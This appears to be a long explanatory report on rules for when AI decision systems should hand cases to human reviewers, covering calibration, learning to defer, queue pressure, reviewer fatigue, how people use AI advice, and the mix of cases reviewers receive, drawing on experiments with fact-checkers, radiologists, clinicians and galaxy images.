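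A computer can't easily minimise this loss directly. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps and follows the slope of the loss downwards, but a small step usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. Mozannar and Sontag therefore substitute a smooth loss. They treat "hand over" as one more possible answer and have the model divide a total of 1 among all the answers. If *q*(*y*) is the share it gives to the right answer and *q*(defer) the share it gives to handing over, the loss on one case is

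−log *q*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} × log *q*(defer).

This substitute loss falls as the model gives more weight to the right answer. It also falls as the model gives more weight to handing over, but only on cases that the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising it leads to the best possible rule, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The choice of substitute matters in practice. When they trained an image classifier with their own version of the loss used by Madras and colleagues, the classifier learned never to hand over a case.

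When there are several experts to choose from, the 2020 substitute adds a term for every expert who was right, so cases that many experts get right have extra influence on training, and adding redundant experts can make the system's own predictions worse. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, instead estimate separately how likely the system and each expert are to be right. Their loss did better than the 2020 one in all 36 matched comparisons on a set of clothing images. Separate probabilities should also be easier for an office to check against its records.

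### What each method needs

| Method | Data |
|---|---|
| One confidence cut-off | Past cases with known right answers, to check calibration; reviewers' average error rate |
| A cut-off for each type of case | The same, plus reviewers' error rate on each type |
| Learning to defer | For each training case, its details, the right answer and a person's own decision |

Few offices will have the data for learning to defer, because they seldom record both a person's decision and an independent right answer for the same case. Mozannar and Sontag compared their method for learning to defer with one that trains separate models to estimate the system's and the person's chances of being right, then gives the case to whichever has the higher chance. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten categories perfectly, their method got 70.12% of images right and the alternative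 got 62.33%. With the full training set, their method's average advantage was about one percentage point.

In a test based on real people's labels, their method reached 96.29% accuracy and the alternative reached 95.09%. However, their method handed 48% of the images to people, compared with 21% for the alternative, so the extra accuracy took more than twice as much human work. An office with a cap on human reviews could not have used it that way. Neither test included a separate cut-off for each type of case, which needs only a short table of error rates that staff and auditors can read.

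Whichever method an office uses, it has to test the combined decisions for fairness. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged as hate speech than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for a classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated reviewer. When a rule sent each tweet to whichever seemed more likely to be right, the gap grew to 0.449.

### Poor calibration

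Chow's rule is optimal only if the system's probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls "impossible in practice". *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when the probabilities are far off. They addressed this by using several thresholds, related to the different classes of answer. The 2018 paper instead sets separate limits on the shares of positive and negative cases that the system may hand over, which avoids relying on the probabilities or the costs.

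A language model's confidence score can be misleading. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer each question 20 times and used the share of matching answers as the confidence score. On school maths problems, the smaller model's score was close to its accuracy. On medical exam questions, accuracy hardly varied between scores below 100%, and even when all 20 answers matched, one model was right only 79% of the time and the other 68%. With a 90% cut-off, the benefits office would accept all of those unanimous answers at an expected cost of £21 or £32 each, when a review would cost £10.

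The office might not notice, because it often learns the right answer only for cases that a person has reviewed. If the system happens to do well on the first few reviews at some confidence level, the rule stops sending such cases to people, and the office gets no further evidence to correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues address this by using a deliberately low estimate of the system's accuracy at each level until enough reviews have accumulated. On the medical questions, a rule that used the confidence score without adjustment led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best version of their method. A simpler safeguard is to send people a random sample of the cases above the cut-off.

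### When ranking by confidence fails

An overconfident system can still rank its cases correctly by how likely it is to be right, and then the office only needs to move the cut-off. If the ranking is wrong, handing over the cases the system is least confident about may leave it with cases it is more likely to get wrong.

Doku (2026) shows in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that raising the cut-off never lowers the accuracy of the cases the system keeps if, and only if, there is no "inversion zone", a band of confidence in which the system is right more often than it is above that band. Doku acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and focuses on what causes inversions. The main distinction is between uncertainty from missing data, which confidence scores usually capture, and uncertainty from changed circumstances, which they often miss.

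Doku tested this with film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. For users the model had never seen, dropping the least confident predictions steadily reduced the typical error, from 1.057 rating points with none dropped to 1.012 with a quarter dropped. When the model had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, dropping a tenth of the predictions reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping a quarter raised it to 1.035, which was worse than dropping none. The system was confident about some users because it had many of their ratings, but those ratings were out of date. A benefits system could fail in the same way after a change in the housing rules if it was most confident about claimants with long records under the old rules.

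A better confidence score can help. Doku trained five copies of the film model from different random starting points and treated disagreement between them as uncertainty. Dropping the least certain quarter of predictions cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001, although the error rose slightly at one point as more predictions were dropped. Predicting which cases will be exceptions worked less well. A classifier trained to spot the predictions with the largest errors scored 0.71 on its training data and 0.62 on later ratings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A list of "unusual cases" drawn from last year's mistakes may similarly go out of date.

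An office can check for inversions by sorting recent decisions with known outcomes into bands of confidence and seeing whether accuracy rises from each band to the next. Passing the check doesn't make a system useful. In Doku's test on 10,000 hospital stays, a model that assigned patients to care pathways had no inversions, but its accuracy was low:

| Minimum confidence | Cases the system keeps | Accuracy on those cases |
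|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

If the hospital required 93% accuracy, staff would still have to handle 97% of the cases.

### Information missing from the records

An office will usually compare the system with its staff by looking at past decisions. The comparison can mislead if staff acted on facts that nobody recorded. For example, Pugnana and colleagues note that doctors deciding whether to admit patients with internal bleeding may consider blood-thinning drugs, which the standard risk score does not include.

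*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) uses a small example to show how such records can make the wrong decision-maker look better. Restated in terms of a drug, the example involves patients who look identical on file. Half gain 2 points of health with the drug and nothing without it. The other half gain nothing with the drug and 1 point without it. Doctors can partly tell the two groups apart at the bedside, so they give the drug to 80% of the patients it helps and 20% of the rest, for an average gain of 1.2 points.

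In the records, patients who took the drug gained 1.6 points on average, because doctors had mostly chosen the people it would help. A system trained on those records would predict an average gain of 1.6 points from giving everyone the drug, compared with 1.2 under the doctors' decisions. The actual gain from giving everyone the drug would be only 1.0. A deferral rule based on this comparison would let the system decide for these patients, even though the doctors treat them better.

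Gao and Yin assume a limit on how far hidden facts could have influenced past decisions, then judge the system by its worst possible result within that limit. If hidden facts could have made the odds of treatment up to four times higher or lower than those estimated from the records, giving everyone the drug might yield anything from 1 to 4 points. The worst case is below the doctors' 1.2, so the patients stay with the doctors. The limit is hard to choose and depends on knowledge of the work or on further data. If the office sets it too high, almost every case will go to a person. Where the stakes allow, randomly assigning some cases to the system and others to staff gives a fair comparison without assuming a limit.

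### Queues

A monthly cap of 200 reviews does not account for when cases arrive. If 100 arrive in the first week, they have to queue. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) count this delay as a drawback of handing a case to a person, one that grows with the backlog. They prove that under the best rule, the system keeps riskier cases as the queue lengthens. If the system becomes less reliable, the best rule sends more cases to people.

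These two adjustments conflict when a system starts to fail during a busy period. Wang and Rachev show that beyond a certain combination of caseload and unreliability, no rule can maintain the required standard without the queue growing forever. Their result comes from a mathematical model, not a working office, but it implies that past that point adjusting the cut-off is not enough and the office needs more reviewers or a better system.

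Saketos and colleagues analyze a similar model with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. One question arrives in every round, the experts finish a review in 35% of rounds, and at most eight questions can wait. If questions never had to wait, the system should answer whenever it was at least 75% likely to be right. With the waiting penalty included, the cut-off in their formula is at most about 69% when the queue is empty, and it falls as the queue grows. Once eight questions are waiting, the system has to answer every new question. The model assumes that experts are never wrong, so the cut-offs would be lower with real reviewers.

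A cut-off that moves with the backlog treats identical cases differently. A claim at 65% confidence might go to a person in a quiet week and to the system in a busy one. An office can avoid this by keeping the cut-off fixed and letting waiting times vary, or reduce it by having a person decide every case below a set confidence level. If the cut-off does move, the office should record its value for every case so that an auditor can check whether the system followed the rule.

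### Reviewers whose skill changes

Reviewers' error rates can change within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If the error rate of the benefits office's reviewers increased by a similar amount, from 6% to 17%, the expected cost of a review would rise from £10 to £21 and the cut-off would fall from 90% to 79%.

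Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a rule that accounts for how many cases the reviewer has already handled in the session. They assume that the reviewer's accuracy rises during a warm-up period and then declines with fatigue, for example starting at 90%, peaking at 100% and falling towards 70%. The office sets a minimum and maximum share of cases for people, such as 55% to 65%, and the rule learns when in the session to send cases to the reviewer. On image datasets, it was more accurate than earlier methods at the same coverage, but it was tested with simulated reviewers whose accuracy followed the assumed curve and recovered only between sessions.

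Mou and colleagues don't assume a particular curve. Their model learns from the order of the cases and from whether the reviewer's recent decisions were right. They compared it with a standard learning-to-defer model that ignores time:

| Test | Standard model | Model that tracks the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday images, annotator with the largest gain | 90.38% | 93.70% |
| Everyday images, annotator with the smallest gain | 93.93% | 94.84% |
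| Hate speech, steadily declining reviewer | 90.70% | 92.05% |
| Chest X-rays, general patients | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays, emergency patients | 0.774 | 0.806 |

The X-ray figures measure how well the system separates patients with a condition from those without it, again on a scale from 0.5 to 1. All the reviewers in the table are simulated. For the X-rays, the researchers took the pattern of fatigue from a study of trainee radiologists and exaggerated it to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a real department should expect smaller gains. The image results are more convincing because the researchers also replayed the real answers of three annotators, with gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest could be due to chance.

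Most of the improvement on images came from knowing how accuracy usually changes over a session. When the researchers withheld all information about whether the reviewer had been right, accuracy fell by at most 0.36 points. An office could therefore get much of the benefit from average error rates by time of day, without tracking individuals. This would also avoid the risk, which Mou and colleagues raise, that managers could use the records to monitor staff. Tracking individuals also has a practical weakness, because a system that has stopped sending cases to a tired reviewer can't detect when that person has recovered.

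Besides lowering the cut-off, the office could respond to fatigue with breaks or shorter shifts. At 79% confidence, each case the system keeps has an expected error cost of £21, while sending it to a fresh reviewer with a 6% error rate would cost £10. The office should compare the £11 difference per case with the cost of the breaks or shorter shifts.

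## Choosing between automation, advice and unaided judgement

Under the thresholds in the previous section, each case goes either to the system or to a person. An office can also let a person decide after seeing the system's answer. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how people use such advice, used the measurements to design a deferral rule, and tested the rule on new people. Their August 2026 revision adds a projection for a much stronger AI model.

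### People's accuracy at each probability

Suppose a calibrated system estimates that a statement has probability *x* of being true. If it decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above 50% and "false" when it is lower. Its chance of being right is therefore the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. At *x* = 81% it answers "true" and is right 81% of the time, and at *x* = 24% it answers "false" and is right 76% of the time.

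Agarwal and colleagues write *V*(*x*) for the chance that a person decides correctly after seeing the same probability, *x*. The person may also have other information, such as web search results. The system should decide wherever *V*(*x*) is below the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*, because the person would make more mistakes there, and the person should decide wherever *V*(*x*) is higher. This assumes that all errors are equally bad and that the person's time costs nothing.

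A perfectly rational reviewer would reject the system's answer only when their own evidence outweighed the system's probability. *V*(*x*) could then never fall below the system's accuracy, so saving time would be the only reason to automate. If *V*(*x*) does fall below it, people are misusing the information they have, because they would do better by copying the system.

The shape of *V*(*x*) determines how much the reviewer should see. Suppose an office has equal numbers of statements at 24% and 81%. In the experiment described below, people who saw those figures were right about 73% and 79% of the time, an average of 76%. If they saw the average figure of 52.5% for every statement instead, they would be right only about 63% of the time. If *V*(*x*) sags like this between its points, it is convex, and the reviewer should see the exact probability. The curve could bulge upwards instead if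 a confident figure made people stop checking. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of recruiters by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which a less precise AI led to better decisions overall.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. A message of "70%" must have the same effect whether the system calculated 70% for that statement or 70% is the average for statements at 50% and 90%. If the assumption holds, one experiment in which people see every probability is enough to predict the accuracy of any rule that combines automation with advice. An office whose staff already see a calibrated probability could use its own records instead, as long as it later learns the right answers.

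### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues asked 1,501 American adults on an online research platform to each judge whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements in the database were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had recalibrated. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, had no internet access, but participants could search Google. They saw the right answer after each statement and earned 35 cents for each one they got right, plus a chance at $20 that grew with their accuracy.

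Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying GPT-4o. The averages hide large differences between statements:

| Probability shown | System's own answer is right | People are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 65% | 65% | 67% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did worse than the system when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, and better in between. A statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the curve was convex. The best rule was therefore to let the system decide outside that range, and to show people the exact probability and let them decide within it.

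Before the second stage of the experiment in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) publicly registered the rules they would test. In September 2024, two thousand new participants judged eight statements under each of five rules, in random order.

| Rule | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Selective automation, people see the probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
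| Selective automation, people get no advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything with three-level advice | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Under the two rules with automation, people judged only the statements in the middle band. The researchers calculated the system's accuracy on the rest from its calibrated probabilities. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 73.3% for full automation.

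Selective automation with advice beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points, so involving people helped. It also beat having people decide every case with advice, by 2.6 points. But once the system had taken the cases it was confident about, advice added only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People saw the advice only when GPT-4o was unsure, and its probabilities are not very informative in those cases.

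Withholding the advice also saved time. When people decided every case and saw the probability, they spent about 45 seconds on each statement. Selective automation cut the average across all statements, including the automated ones, to 20 seconds with advice and 16 seconds without it. The 4-second difference arose partly because the rule without advice automates a slightly wider band. An office might reasonably accept 0.2 points less accuracy to save a fifth of its reviewers' remaining time.

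Advice matters much more in an office that can't automate at all. Showing participants the probability raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, and showing them one of only three figures (24%, 57% or 81%) worked just as well.

To test whether software could make better use of people's judgements, Agarwal and colleagues also fitted a model that combined each participant's stated probability with GPT-4o's. It was right 75.3% of the time, so asking every reviewer for an opinion and combining it with the system's in this way would be barely more accurate than selective automation.

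### How far the predictions hold

Thresholds based on reviewers' past error rates treat those rates as fixed, but reviewers who know the rule can learn something from the fact that a case has reached them. Suppose a system may only answer "true", much as the Scottish system may only award, and does so above a threshold of 58%. Agarwal and colleagues predict that people who know this would judge the remaining statements correctly 65.3% of the time, compared with the 61.2% achieved by people who judged the same statements without knowing of any such rule. Immigration officers make the same adjustment when they grow suspicious of files that the software did not approve.

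The predictions in the table were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people deciding without advice, who did better than predicted. This is probably because the statements GPT-4o was confident about were also easier for people, so its confidence was related to their accuracy even when they couldn't see it. That violates the assumption that only the displayed probability matters.

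The violation did little damage because people and GPT-4o mostly had different information. The correlation between their assessments was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. A case worker and a system that read the same file would overlap far more. Suppose they have identical information and the system shows "50%" for a group of statements. The case worker is always right if the information settles every statement and the 50% is just an average of true and false ones, but is right only half the time if the information settles none of them. An office where the case worker and the system read the same file should test its rule before relying on the predicted accuracy.

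The format of the advice may also matter. Participants in the fact-checking experiment always saw numbers, but many systems give only a verdict, such as "high risk". Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 Americans how likely it was that people in photographs were over 21. An AI then told them whether each person was "more likely" over or under 21, and they could revise their answers.

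Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a strong opinion. If they already put the chance above about 62% and the AI said "over 21", their estimates hardly moved on average. In a standard model of belief updating, people near 50% would move the most. The pattern appeared whether or not participants knew how accurate the AI was. An office that measures *V*(*x*) with probabilities therefore shouldn't assume that staff will respond the same way to verdicts.

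The statements in the fact-checking experiment were also politically neutral, and participants could earn money for being right. People may use advice differently when they want a particular answer to be true.

### Overconfidence in one's own information

People can do worse than the advice they are given if they overrule it on weaker evidence. Suppose a system gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, but a reviewer's web search suggests that it is false, and such searches point to the right answer 70% of the time. The system's estimate amounts to odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "true". Multiplying these by 3/7 to account for the search gives odds of 12 to 7, or a 63% chance that the statement is true, so the reviewer should still answer "true".

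When the system gives a claim an 80% chance of being true and a search points to "false", a reviewer who believes their searches are right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 1/9. That leaves a 31% chance that the claim is true, so they answer "false". This reviewer follows every search and is right 70% of the time, because that is how often the searches are actually right. Copying the system would make them right 80% of the time. When the system gives a 50% chance, the same overconfidence does no harm, because following the search is then the best anyone can do.

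Distrust of the system can produce the same mistake. A reviewer who knows that their searches are right 70% of the time, but treats the system's 80% as 60%, calculates a 39% chance of "true" and also answers "false". The curve *V*(*x*) therefore can't show whether overconfidence or distrust caused the mistake.

To separate overconfidence from neglect of the AI, Agarwal and colleagues used the participants' answers without advice to estimate how informative their own evidence was. They then compared the weight people gave to that evidence and to GPT-4o's probability with the weight a rational person would have given each. People gave far too much weight to their own evidence and nearly the right weight to GPT-4o's probability. Correcting only the overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting only the neglect of the AI by 0.1, out of a possible 2.2. The analysis assumes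 that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers had not registered it in advance.

The raw answers also suggest overconfidence. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true, and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false.

These people underestimated how often they were wrong, which was a bigger problem than their lack of trust in the AI. Seeing the right answer after every statement evidently wasn't enough to correct this, although 30 statements gave them little practice. The researchers did not test any training aimed at overconfidence.

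An office could instead exaggerate the system's confidence, for example by displaying every probability of 75% or more as 100%. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best exaggeration of this kind would bring accuracy to 74.7% if people kept responding to the figures as before. Once people learned what the figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unexaggerated figures.

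Reduced effort was a smaller problem than overconfidence. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o's probability was 100% than when it was 50%. But seeing the probabilities barely reduced the quality of their own evidence overall, although it did reduce it somewhat on statements that GPT-4o confidently rated as false.

### Radiologists made a different mistake

An earlier experiment found the opposite bias in professionals. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without probabilities from an image-reading model, and compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five specialists. The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average.

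The radiologists moved their own probabilities about 18% closer to the model's when they could see its figures. The advice helped when the model gave a condition a very low probability, but did harm when its prediction was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to their own reading and to the model's. A rational person would give each a weight of 1, but the radiologists gave 0.88 to their own reading and only 0.26 to the model's. A similar calculation for the fact-checkers gives 1.6 for their own evidence and 0.8 for GPT-4o's.

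Giving good advice too little weight can't by itself make decisions worse than they would be without advice, since a person who moves too little in the right direction still gets closer to the right answer. The harm came from the radiologists' second mistake, which was to treat the model's probability as independent evidence although the model had read the same X-ray. In 22.5% of assessments, this double counting would move a radiologist's estimate in the opposite direction from a rational reader's, and in those cases the advice increased the radiologists' errors.

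The best rule for these radiologists therefore made little use of advice. For one common finding, if missing it was serious enough, the rule sent 51% of cases to a radiologist, who in most of those cases would decide without seeing the model's answer.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the X-ray experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have called for a clear separation between the roles of AI and radiologists. In that experiment, access to the patient's clinical history, which the model lacked, cut the radiologists' average error by 4%.

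In the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. The two experiments can't settle this, because they also differed in the task, the AI, and how much the AI's information overlapped with people's. Only 16% of the radiologists said they thought the AI was inaccurate, so if most of them distrusted it, they didn't say so. Overconfidence may also matter among professionals. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

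An office can choose between automation, advice and unaided judgement by comparing its staff's accuracy with and without advice at each level of the system's confidence. It can do this even if the cause of their errors remains unclear, since neither study shows which mistake a particular office's staff make.

### What changes with a stronger system

*V*(*x*) describes people, so Agarwal and colleagues could keep it fixed and replace GPT-4o's probabilities with those of a newer model. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements.

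| System | Full automation | People decide everything and see the probability | Selective automation with advice | Share of cases that go to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no web search | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With Sol and web search, people would still receive 13.9% of the cases under the best rule, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points over full automation, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-4o. Sol rarely gives a probability near 50%, and most of the cases people would receive fall near the edges of the 33–69% band, where they are barely more accurate than the system.

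Of 1,000 statements, people would check 139 and prevent about four errors. Using the earlier benefits office figures of £4 per review and £100 per error, the checks would cost £556 and save about £400. With GPT-4o, people would make 455 checks, which would cost £1,820 and save about £2,300.

Having people decide everything would now lower accuracy from 86.4% to 83.0%, adding 34 errors per 1,000 statements, even though they would all see Sol's probability.

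The projection assumes that people would treat Sol's probabilities exactly as participants in 2024 treated GPT-4o's, but their behaviour may well change. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that hospital radiologists using an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned when the AI was right, or stopped checking. If reviewers came to copy Sol more often, keeping them would cause fewer extra errors, but they would also correct fewer of Sol's mistakes.

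The database also contains errors. The researchers examined 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the recorded answer and found that the recorded answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share is typical, Sol's true error rate is nearer 5% than 14%. But the faulty answers also make people look less accurate than they are.

If human involvement makes decisions less accurate, a requirement that a person decide every case needs a justification other than accuracy, such as the affected person's claim to be heard or the need for someone who can answer for the decision. These reasons matter a great deal when an office refuses someone a benefit, but little when the question is a football club's founding date. An office that relies on them can require a person only for the decisions where they apply, and estimate how many extra errors it is accepting.

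The office should also write the reason for human review into the rule, because it affects what reviewers should do. Reviewers who are there to prevent errors should usually leave the system's answer unchanged when its confidence is high, but if their job is to hear the claimant, they have to consider what the claimant says even then.

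## How people handle the cases sent to them

A cut-off based on reviewers' past error rates is right only if those rates stay the same once an AI system starts choosing which cases they review. Researchers have tested that assumption with wildlife photos, hospital patients, financial decisions and galaxies, and found that it is often wrong.

### Telling people that the system has deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test using photos from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. About seven in ten of these photos contain no animal. A group of AI models scored each photo for the presence of an animal, and a rule sent photos with middling scores to people. On past records, the AI was right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%. The chosen rule deferred 1% of photos.

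The researchers then asked 198 people recruited online to judge 80 deferred photos each. Participants saw no information from the AI for a quarter of the photos. For the rest, they were told that the AI had deferred, shown its prediction, or both. They were right 58.4% of the time with no information and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Seeing the prediction lowered their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

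Even the best of these figures is far below 96.1%. The gap shows that a reviewer's general accuracy is a poor predictor of their accuracy on deferred cases, although the participants were not the original volunteers and the researchers had chosen the photos so that the AI was wrong on exactly half of them.

Seeing the AI's prediction did harm because people and the AI found the same photos difficult. When the AI was right, most people would have given the same answer anyway, so seeing the prediction raised accuracy by only 5.1 points. When it was wrong, more people were open to being misled, and accuracy fell by 8.7 points. People were also more likely to adopt the AI's answer when they were unsure of their own.

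This result depends on how often the AI is right about the cases it defers. If the two effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help if the AI were right on more than 63% of those cases. A benefits office with a 90% cut-off defers many claims that its system would have decided correctly, so it can't assume that hiding the system's answer is best.

Bondi and colleagues suspect the deferral message helped because people expected a hard photo and concentrated more, but the researchers didn't record how long people took. Two conservation experts also did better on the same task with the message, although the other effects differed between them. The researchers do not expect the pattern to hold for every task.

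### Withheld predictions and missed treatments

A deferral message had a worse effect on hospital clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 of them written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease called COPD, and each is treated differently. A patient may have any combination of the three, so the clinicians had to make three decisions per case.

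Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, 125 clinicians saw the AI's score for all three causes. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any score likely to mislead them. The table covers only decisions for which the AI's score was marked for withholding.

| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores withheld |
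|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients treated among those who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients left untreated among those who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed almost all the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Clinicians missed about as many needed treatments after a deferral as after bad advice, and significantly more than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error for these patients. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant.

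The study offers two tentative explanations but can't distinguish between them. Clinicians may have taken a deferral on heart failure to mean that the AI had found none. Or the causes with a visible score may have come to mind more easily, drawing attention away from heart failure, which had no score.

The study already used two obvious safeguards. Before starting, clinicians had to confirm that after a deferral the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". They also had to rate the likelihood of all three causes for every patient, so they could not skip the deferred one. A similar problem could therefore arise in a benefits office where the system fills in a claimant's housing and childcare entitlements but leaves disability to the case worker. Case workers could miss disability awards even if the form requires an answer.

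Experience with decision-support tools might help people handle deferred cases. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, the share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points after a deferral, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians.

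The experiment favored the AI in one way, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They withheld all the wrong scores and a few correct ones, whereas a system in real use would show some wrong scores. They also always presented the cases without AI first, so tiredness could account for part of the change.

### Effects on later advice

If a system sometimes gives no advice, people may also treat its later advice differently. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed the decisions of 455 people, who each made eight personal finance choices, such as which credit card to get. Each choice had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

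One group received advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI advises when its input is judged beneficial, and on two of the middle decisions this group saw only "No advice available." Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
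| People who rated their financial skill highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect differed significantly between more and less confident people, although the fall among the less confident could be due to chance. It did not differ significantly with actual skill, measured by how good people's first choices were.

Abstaining seems to have done more to keep confident people taking the AI's advice than to make them take it more often. When their first choice was poor, those who always received advice took it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later, while those whose AI abstained went from 60.6% to 67.2%. The researchers attribute this to mental effort, because confident people reported less of it when the AI abstained. But in their own analysis, effort accounts for only about 2 points of the 15-percentage-point difference.

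In this experiment, all the advice was sound and the AI abstained at random. Accepting more of the advice therefore did no harm, and people couldn't learn anything from which decisions the AI skipped. In an office, the system would abstain on hard cases, and some of its remaining advice would be wrong. A case worker who trusts it more because it sometimes abstains would also accept more of its mistakes.

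### Lopsided queues

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays: a confidence cut-off, a comparison of the model's confidence with the chance of human error, and a form of learning to defer. Only 3.21% of the X-rays in the training data showed a collapsed lung. When set to hand over about 10% of all X-rays, the methods handed over between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. Models have few examples of a rare class to train on and are less confident about it.

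The rare class does not always make up most of the queue. If a method defers 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays, including 48% of the 321 that show a collapsed lung, about 154 of the deferred X-rays show the condition. That is about 15% of the queue, roughly five times the condition's share of all the X-rays. But when the researchers made one class of galaxy images scarce in the training data, its share of the deferred images rose from about half to about 90% under two of the methods and to 67% under the third.

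In a study of how the mix of deferred cases affects the people who handle them, 226 participants each sorted 150 deferred galaxy images into smooth and non-smooth. One group got images that were 90% smooth, another got images that were 90% non-smooth, and a third got an even mix. Participants weren't told the mix or whether their answers were right.

| Set | Right on smooth galaxies | Right on non-smooth galaxies | Right overall |
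|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Even mix | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the overall averages. In both lopsided sets, people were least accurate on the class that made up most of the images, so their overall accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower than with an even mix.

The result looks more like the test-taker's effect than the better-known prevalence effect. Students in a multiple-choice exam expect the right answers to be spread across the options, so after answering "B" five times in a row they begin to doubt themselves and change a right answer. In the prevalence effect, people searching for something rare, such as a weapon in luggage, miss it more often because it is rare. That would have hurt accuracy on the scarce class, but the opposite happened here.

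In the set that was 90% smooth, the accuracy figures imply that participants answered "smooth" only about 57% of the time. That is much closer to the even split they may have expected than to the actual 90%.

Pesenti and colleagues also offer weaker evidence, from an analysis they call exploratory. In the lopsided sets, switches that ended longer runs of identical answers were more likely to be wrong. But some of this would happen even if runs had no effect on people. Long runs in a mostly smooth set tend to be runs of "smooth", so the answer that ends one is "non-smooth", which is usually wrong in that set.

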